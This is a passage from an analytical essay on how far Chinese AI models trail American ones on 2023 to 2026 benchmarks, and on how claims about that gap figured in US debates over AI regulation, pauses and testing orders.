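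The lag also depended on which index scaling01 used. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, based on a preliminary score of 155.5 that scaling01 calculated. Agent tasks and fairly short programming problems make up 58 percent of the first index, which scaling01 regards as a measure of everyday usefulness. The second index gives more credit for solving problems that few other models can solve.

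Government testers found a clear weakness in Kimi K3 a week later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In a second test, each model tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. These results are preliminary and cover only one field, but they show that a model can be near the top in web design and well behind in a harder task.

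Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model entered the Artificial Analysis index in fourth place. In Moonshot's own test of practical computing tasks, it scored 65.7 percent, just below Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (66.4) and above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2). DeepSeek's results in the spring had shown that a developer's figures can differ substantially from those of outside testers.

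Moonshot also removed hacking-related material from parts of the new model's training, and reported that this lowered the model's score on an internal hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81.0. Future comparisons of hacking ability will therefore reflect Chinese labs' decisions about what to release as well as their technical ability.

### The dispute over the present gap

The main 2026 estimates are easiest to compare side by side.

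| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | March | Users' votes on Arena | 39 points |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | 8 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, nine benchmarks | 6 months |
| Clark, quoting UK AISI | July | Open-weight models, hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | July | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | July | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
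| 凤凰网, reporting Bloomberg Intelligence | October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, LiveBench | 3 percent |

The lags given in months in the table are all backward-looking, and all but one are between four and eight months. The exception comes from the index weighted most heavily towards routine work.

People who think the true gap is larger often point to how the models perform outside benchmarks. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research institute, told China Daily (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026) that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and in using tools. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that DeepSeek was too short of computing power to serve V4 to large numbers of customers. This shortage limits V4's effect on the economy, however well it scores on benchmarks.

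Usage figures support the opposite conclusion. V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens in 30 days on OpenRouter, more than any other model there. This shows that it was good enough for a lot of work at its price, but provides little evidence of whether it could do the hardest work.

#### Distillation

Some of the Chinese progress came from distillation, in which a lab trains its model on a stronger model's answers or has the stronger model grade its own model's answers. Anthropic has said several times that it traced large-scale distillation to Chinese labs. The Council on Foreign Relations claimed that distillation saved DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research costs.

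Nobody outside the labs knows how much distillation contributed. scaling01 looked for its effect in the Artificial Analysis scores and found that Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. That would fit an increase in distillation, but scaling01 also offered other explanations: following is easier than leading, labs can train for the skills that public tests measure, and picking the two fastest Chinese labs overstates China's progress. The timing alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

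Distillation might also leave gaps in what a model can do. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor hacking results. This is plausible because American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a model trained on their models' outputs has fewer examples to learn from.

Distillation is no reason to discount a Chinese model's score, because the model has the ability however it was acquired. Distillation does matter for forecasts, because a lab that relies on American models for training can follow closely but will have trouble getting ahead, and it may fall back if American companies shut it out. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported on 27 November that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months, and named a crackdown on distillation, export controls and China's still-maturing chips as the pressures on Chinese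 labs.

A nine-month lag is only slightly longer than the one CAISI had measured in May. The figure is compatible with the shorter lags measured over the summer if it is read as a warning about how long the lag might become.

#### Unreleased models

American companies sometimes use a model for months before the public can. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company gave it to a limited group of outside organisations on 7 April. The public got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, on 9 June. Someone measuring the lag could reasonably start from any of these dates, which span three and a half months.

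For a business choosing a model, only the public release date matters. The internal date is more relevant to a government worried about what a rival's military or research labs could do, but a fair comparison would then also use internal dates for Chinese models, which are usually unknown. scaling01 thought that longer safety testing by American labs might add about a month to the true lag.

#### The forward-looking lag

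scaling01 also projected when Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161. The trend for all leading Chinese models pointed to 7 March 2027, and Moonshot's own steeper trend to 23 December 2026. scaling01 called these lags of 11 and about 8.6 months, but counted from the April release. Counted from mid-July, when Kimi K3 appeared, the forward-looking lags were about 7.7 and 5.2 months.

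Both are at least as long as the backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, because Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year and Moonshot 13.8, by scaling01's estimate. Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed by an average of eight points and four months since January 2026. At Moonshot's pace, making up eight points would take seven months.

The forecasts are fragile, though. The same method predicted that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never catch up on Epoch AI's. A lab's next release can change its trend considerably, and scaling01's trends rested on a handful of record-setting models.

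### Was "years behind" right for 2023?

China surpassed GPT-4 14 months after its release. The Chinese researchers in the *Foreign Affairs* essay had put the lag at at least two or three years, roughly twice as long or longer. "Years, not months" was therefore wrong about the best model of 2023, though it was right that China was well behind.

Some Chinese experts still think the longer estimate was correct. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it. DW described the earlier gap as up to five years. Neither report gives a method for its figure, and both figures are hard to reconcile with a Chinese model passing GPT-4 in May 2024, before DeepSeek's V3 or R1 existed.

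The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates allows for a longer lag. If GPT-4's true score was near the top of its range, Chinese models passed it later than May 2024. But DeepSeek's R1 scored well above the whole range in January 2025, so even on the assumptions most favorable to the essay, the lag behind GPT-4 was at most about 22 months.

### Was the gap growing or shrinking?

The lag did grow after GPT-4's release. Each month that China had no model as good added a month to the lag, which went from about nine months at the end of 2023 to 14 the following May. Anyone who said in the summer of 2023 that China was falling further behind would have been right for nearly a year. But a follower's lag normally grows until its next record-setting model, and the forecasts were about a more lasting increase.

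After May 2024 the gap went down, up and down again. The table uses Epoch AI's index, with scaling01's preliminary figure for Kimi K3.

| Date | Leading American model | Leading Chinese model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 (142.7) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.3) | 3.4 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | Qwen3-Max (145.3) | 8.7 |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 (160) | Kimi K3 (155.5) | 4.5 |

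The best evidence for the pessimists is that the gap widened during 2025, which R1's fame has obscured. By the end of that year no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then more than eight months old. In Arena's ratings, the American lead grew from five points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026. A rising need for computing power, combined with the export controls, could explain the widening, as could a run of strong American releases. The gap had partly closed by July, which suggests that whatever held Chinese labs back in 2025 did not keep them from regaining ground.

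The individual scores have wide margins of error, especially Qwen3-Max's, so the exact differences between them mean little. The lag in months is steadier evidence. It reached 14 months in May 2024 and has since moved between a few months and about eight or nine, with no lasting trend in either direction.

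## The argument over regulation in Washington, 2023 to 2026

Senators began debating AI rules in May 2023, before anyone had good measurements of China's lag. They relied on witnesses, including Sam Altman, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Jeffrey Ding. All three thought the United States was ahead and supported some regulation. They differed on whether rules could make the country lose its lead and on what Congress should do.

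### Three hearings in 2023

On 16 May Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government might require licences and safety tests for AI models above a certain level of ability. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who wanted a new agency for the technology, asked what its dangers would be. Altman replied that it could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). He also worried about burdening small companies with rules that only firms like OpenAI could afford to follow.

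Altman made the remark about China when asked about the drawbacks of a policy he had just suggested. Without that context, the remark sounds like opposition to regulation. When Welch compared a licence for an AI system to one for a nuclear reactor, Altman called the comparison "a great analogy".

Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July. He had been in China a month earlier, talking to the main institutions working on artificial general intelligence, and he thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he described Chinese systems as mostly copycats, not nearly as good as those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He had also sat on a panel in Tianjin for China's top 50 AI start-ups and estimated that about 40 of them sold mainly to state security.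 He said they were extremely good at recognising faces and voices, but that China was not close in reasoning or planning.

Russell added that China clearly intended to lead the world and was probably investing more public money than the United States, though less private money. His account fits the chatbot tests of that summer, but a country that copies others can still follow closely, and he did not estimate how far behind China was. He named Britain, the home of DeepMind, as America's closest competitor, which suggests that he was judging countries more on basic discoveries than on their ability to build a good chatbot soon.

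Russell's requests to Congress did not depend on China being behind. He wanted a regulatory agency and a law forcing companies to withdraw systems that broke certain rules, such as by helping terrorists build biological weapons. A company could return a system to the market only after showing that the system would not break the rule again. Russell saw "no real tradeoff between safety and innovation", arguing that an AI system that harms people is not good AI.

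Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, linked regulation to the American lead over China. He asked for compulsory safety tests before release and tighter security along the whole supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to finished models. Keeping these out of the wrong hands, he said, would give the United States "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards" on its own companies. Toner, Xiao and Ding had treated the lead as a fact that left room for regulation, while Amodei treated it as something the government had to protect first. His plan therefore relied on effective export controls, but in July 2023 Nvidia could still sell its H800 chip to China without a licence.

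Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, wanted licences too, but thought the United States should agree on safety measures with China "as the first interlocutor". Rules that bound both countries would remove much of the worry about falling behind, if each could check that the other was complying.

Ding testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September. In his written statement, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), he argued that Washington paid too much attention to who invents a technology and too little to diffusion, meaning how widely a country uses it. He divided the measures in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into innovation and diffusion. China's average rank was 13.8 for innovation, close to the United States' 11.9, but 47.2 for diffusion, compared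 with 26.9 for the United States.

Skills showed a similar gap. Ding counted the universities that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, a low bar for teaching the subject well. The United States had 159 and China had 29. He compared China to the Soviet Union after the Second World War, whose technological strength outsiders had overestimated because they looked mainly at its inventions.

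Ding asked Congress to avoid overhyping China's abilities and to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had helped it assess new technologies from 1972 to 1995. He also asked Congress to fund the spread of AI through community colleges and centres that help small businesses adopt it. He repeated that Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months" and wrote that claims American rules would let China race ahead "do not hold water".

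The diffusion figures only weakly support that last statement. They describe the whole economy and give little indication of who would build the best models, and Ding acknowledged that innovation could matter more for military power and control of supply chains. If adoption matters most, as his theory holds, the most damaging rules could be those on how hospitals, banks and employers use AI, since these affect adoption directly. Ding supported "sensible guardrails" but did not specify which ones.

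### The case against a pause

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Eric Schmidt and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objected that a pause would help China catch up and could lead to a more authoritarian kind of AI, as Gordon reported in *ChatGPT's rise has China scrambling to catch up* (2023). They also lobbied against any American regulation of AI because they expected it to slow innovation.

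Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, applied the argument to the military. He told a House subcommittee in July 2023 that China was spending a much larger share of its defence budget on AI than the United States was. That comparison was a reason for the American armed forces to adopt AI faster, but not by itself a reason to oppose safety rules for commercial models.

The case against a pause can be made even if China was far behind. No American law could bind Chinese labs, so a pause might have shortened the American lead by up to six months and brought no benefit. Nobody could measure the lag well enough to guarantee that the United States could safely give up that much of its lead. Congress could add rules later, but if the first country to build very powerful AI gained a permanent advantage, the United States might never catch up once it fell behind.

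The last point is the least convincing. Schmidt had suggested in 2021 that the government wait until something bad happened and then work out how to regulate it. Several senators at the 2023 hearings thought Congress had done roughly that with social media and had still not fixed the damage.

The argument is also much stronger against a pause than against rules that would slow work only a little. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, wanted licences, outside tests and a new agency, but he opposed a moratorium because adversaries were moving ahead and "the world won't wait". His colleague Cory Booker also wanted rules but dismissed a pause, saying "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race".

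Altman also rejected a pause of fixed length and preferred safety standards that a model would have to meet. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told senators that he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problem and did not think a pause was realistic. He said American labs could keep up with foreign rivals in research but should not release a system to a hundred million people without outside review.

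Marcus's proposal was a better answer to the worry about China than reassurance about the American lead, because it would have worked even if the lead was short. It would still have had some drawback, since companies earn money and learn from users once they release a product.

Chinese labs probably would not have overtaken American ones during a six-month pause, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until about eight months after the pause would have ended. But Chinese models lagged by about seven months on average, so a pause could still have used up most of the American lead.

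### How safety advocates used the lag

Some people who wanted to slow AI down replied that China was too far behind to matter. Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, made the strongest claim, saying on a podcast in 2023 that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". The remark later appeared in *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write.

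The post collected similar statements by others. One forum user had written that China lacked both the resources and the interest to compete to build artificial general intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, had apparently argued that the Communist Party would prefer narrow systems it could control to a general one.

In 2023, an AI governance newsletter made a longer version of the case in a discussion of whether the United States had to choose between regulating and competing. It argued that export controls would almost certainly leave China without the chips to train the next generation of models. It also argued that Beijing would sacrifice progress for control, as it had in 2021, when its crackdown on technology companies cut their market value by about $1 trillion. If China did come dangerously close, the newsletter expected Washington to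 have time to respond with trade and investment restrictions.

The prediction about chips failed, because DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. The confidence in a quick American response also looks misplaced, since the United States tightened its controls in October 2023 but Chinese labs stayed within months of the frontier.

The claim about Beijing's preferences is harder to judge. The Chinese government loosened its chatbot rules in 2023 partly because it thought the country was behind, so it was less willing to sacrifice progress than these writers believed. But a government can want excellent chatbots and still not want a system that might escape its control. The success of Chinese models shows that China was not indifferent to AI, but it is much weaker evidence of how the government would treat a system that officials thought was dangerous.

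The argument that a slowdown was safe because China was years behind also held only while the lag lasted. It in effect gave a senator who accepted it in 2023 a reason to oppose a pause in 2025, when the lag had narrowed. Bengio's proposal for an agreement with China did not depend on the lag.

### From "years" to "months"

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the Trump administration began to describe the gap differently. David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Bloomberg that people had thought Chinese models were "years behind" and then realised they were "only months behind", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*.

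Sacks used this in an argument about chip sales, not safety rules. He said that if the United States made it too hard for other countries to buy its chips, Huawei would take the market. He still thought the leading American chips should not go to China. The administration had just scrapped a rule from President Biden's last days in office that would have restricted sales to much of the world. A shorter lag could equally have supported tighter limits, since a lead of a few months could more easily be lost if chips reached China through other countries.

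Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired it, asked how close China was. Altman said that it was hard to tell how far ahead the United States was, but that the lead was "not a huge amount of time", as Goldman reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations* (2025). He asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

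Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) reports that Altman called it "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. When a senator asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set AI standards, he answered, "I don't think we need it," although he thought it could help. The other three witnesses said yes. Altman accepted that there "need to be some guardrails", but in 2023 he had suggested licences and tests.

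The shorter lead may have contributed to this change, but a lot else had changed. Republicans now controlled the Senate and the White House, and Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI safety. OpenAI had become much more commercial. Goldman noted that half the staff who once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the summer of 2024, and that nearly a fifth of the company worked in sales. Altman had suggested licences in 2023 even though he was already worried about China.

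Cruz wanted to beat China, but his evidence about regulation came from Europe. He said the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that the American economy was now more than 50 percent larger, mainly because of technology and shale oil and gas. He blamed heavy European rules for much of the difference in technology. But the two economies differ in many other ways, and Cruz left out China, which had stricter rules for chatbots than the United States and had still produced R1.

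Opponents of regulation had also adopted a version of Ding's point about diffusion. Ding had used slow Chinese adoption to argue that Congress could stay calm about regulation. Cruz argued for fewer rules, saying that American dominance depended on adoption as well as innovation, and promised a bill to remove barriers to it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the most important factor would be "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world".

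The same year, technology lobbyists said that competition with China justified a ten-year ban on state AI laws. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes one who said a "fractured, state-by-state system" would only slow the country down. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it. Senators had many reasons for the vote, including child safety and the rights of states, and the warning about China did not outweigh them.

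The law professors Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a race altogether. Like Toner, they argue that AI has no finish line, and they add that knowledge spreads too quickly for a lead to last. Their best example is OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek and others learned from its release alone that reasoning models were worth building. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a lead in AI is worth having, as in any other industry, but does not justify skipping the usual cost-benefit analysis of a rule.

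They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. They attribute these leads to factories, capital and unwritten manufacturing knowledge, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and staff who change jobs. This argument is persuasive for algorithms but less so for computing power, which also depends on factories and capital, and where the United States still has a large advantage.

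Arbel and Tokson's argument is weakest if AI learns to improve itself, which could make a small lead permanent. Even then, they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let the follower catch up.

### The dispute over who had been wrong

The LessWrong post appeared in 2025, after R1. The writer complained that the forum's members had been confidently wrong about China, always in the same direction, and had mostly not admitted it. The writer said that people had supported pauses because they believed only Western labs mattered, and that they should now reconsider.

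Leahy replied that his remark had been accurate when he made it. He wrote that only American companies were stoking a race to artificial general intelligence in 2023, and that they had since got what they asked for because others had joined. He compared the criticism to blaming the 2008 recession on someone who had said in 2006 that there was no recession. He also said that he often thought aloud on podcasts and often changed his mind.

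The comparison does not work because Leahy was not only describing the present. People were citing China's weakness as a reason to think a slowdown would be safe, and that depended on what China could do during and after it. Someone deciding in 2006 whether to make a two-year loan would likewise have needed a forecast. Leahy also made a causal claim in his reply, which has some support because DeepSeek followed a path that American labs had shown to be worth taking. If American labs had slowed down in 2023, Chinese labs might have been slower as well. This was the slipstream argument from the *Foreign Affairs* essay, and it would have been a sounder basis for his original remark.

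The forum user garrison, whom the post had quoted, defended a narrower claim. He said he had never predicted that China would not race, and had only pointed out that a 793-page report by a government commission contained no evidence for one commissioner's statement that China was racing. He did not think DeepSeek had changed this, because a few ambitious companies are not a national project. When the writer asked what would change his mind, he suggested a government takeover of AI projects or a move to concentrate much of a country's computing power in them. But he accepted that DeepSeek had made the Communist Party more interested in AI.

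Another commenter said that everyone had expected China to follow quickly, and that the actual prediction was that it would not be the first to build dangerous AI. That prediction has not failed, but it is much weaker than "no appreciable risk". And not everyone had expected China to follow quickly, since influential people were saying in 2023 that it trailed by years.

The accuser also overstated the case, claiming that China was "now in the lead". American models stayed ahead on Epoch AI's index throughout 2025, and their lead widened during the year. A more careful respondent conceded that people had been wrong to think Chinese AI was too far behind to matter, but pointed out that this did not prove that China would refuse to follow a Western slowdown and so cause it to fail.

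Toner's argument also no longer depended on a long lead, because by 2025 she doubted that the two countries were in a race at all.

### The 2026 testing order

In May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an order setting up government tests of powerful AI models 90 days before their release. He cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand. According to Sheehan, he told reporters, "We're leading China," and said he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

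Toner, Xiao and Ding had cited the American lead as a reason the country could accept rules, while Trump cited it as a reason to avoid them. Both arguments are logically possible, because the size of a lead does not determine how much a particular rule would reduce it. Trump did not estimate that reduction, and the order made companies' participation voluntary.

About two weeks later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version with a 30-day review period. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treated it as a major change for a government that had spent a year removing AI rules. The order changed the government's tone more than the law, since it gave officials no authority to approve or block a model, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026).

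Trump cancelled one order and signed another soon afterwards, and no new evidence about China explains the change. Sheehan describes the second order as a response to the cybersecurity risks of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which had been known since April. Its testing period was shorter, so companies would wait two months less. That may have been a concession to worry about the US lead over China, but Trump still signed the order.

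Sheehan expected opponents to bring up China again whenever anyone tried to strengthen the order or pass a law. His main answer was that China had largely caught up under much heavier rules. He added that the gap had looked likely to widen when those rules took effect in mid-2023. He also said that Chinese regulators had only a crude understanding of the technology when they began meeting companies about their algorithms in 2022, and that years of such meetings had made their enforcement more reasonable. He wanted American officials to gain similar experience through CAISI, which already tested models with OpenAI and Anthropic.

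Sheehan credited computing power and capital, more than policy, with restoring some of the American advantage during the previous year. He did not estimate how much a 30-day or 90-day wait would hurt an American company.

The debate soon moved on to other policies. In July, after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models, Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks, less than most measurements suggested. He listed three questions that people in Washington were asking: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. None was about whether American companies should have to test their models for safety. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," Ryan Fedasiuk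 of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told him.

By early October Trump was still relying on voluntary measures. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he announced an accord on AI concerns signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies, and rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. His refusal ruled out, for the time being, the kind of agreement Bengio had recommended to the Senate three years earlier.

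### Did beliefs about the gap decide anyone's position?

People rarely say what evidence would change their minds, so the best available test is to compare what they said at different times. If their beliefs about the gap decided their positions on regulation, their positions should have changed when those beliefs did.

| Person | View of the American lead | Position on slowing or regulating AI |
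|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 to 2025 | From a lead worth protecting to "not a huge amount of time" | From licences and tests to much lighter rules |
| Leahy, 2023 to 2025 | From no appreciable foreign risk to other countries having joined the race | Opposed to the race throughout |
| Trump, May to June 2026 | No known change | From cancelling a testing order to signing a shorter one |

Of the three, only Altman changed his view of Chinese competition and his position on regulation together, and his company's interests and the politics of Washington changed at the same time. Leahy revised his view of the competition but still opposed the race. Trump changed his decision even though the gap had not changed. Three cases cannot settle the question, but they suggest that most people chose a position for other reasons and then used whatever was known about China to defend it.

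Opponents of regulation could use almost any evidence about China's progress to support their position. When China seemed far behind, they could argue that rules would waste the American lead, and when it seemed close, that the United States had no time for rules. Some supporters of regulation were just as flexible. They could say that a long lead made rules safe, and later that China's success under heavy rules proved them harmless. Each of these arguments may be reasonable, but someone who uses one and then the other is not basing their position on the size of the gap.

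Beliefs about China affected which policies people would consider. Blumenthal and Booker wanted strict rules but would not support a pause, because they thought rivals would keep going. Neither based this on an estimate of how far behind China was. They cared that China was competing at all, and would probably have said the same whether it was six months behind or three years.
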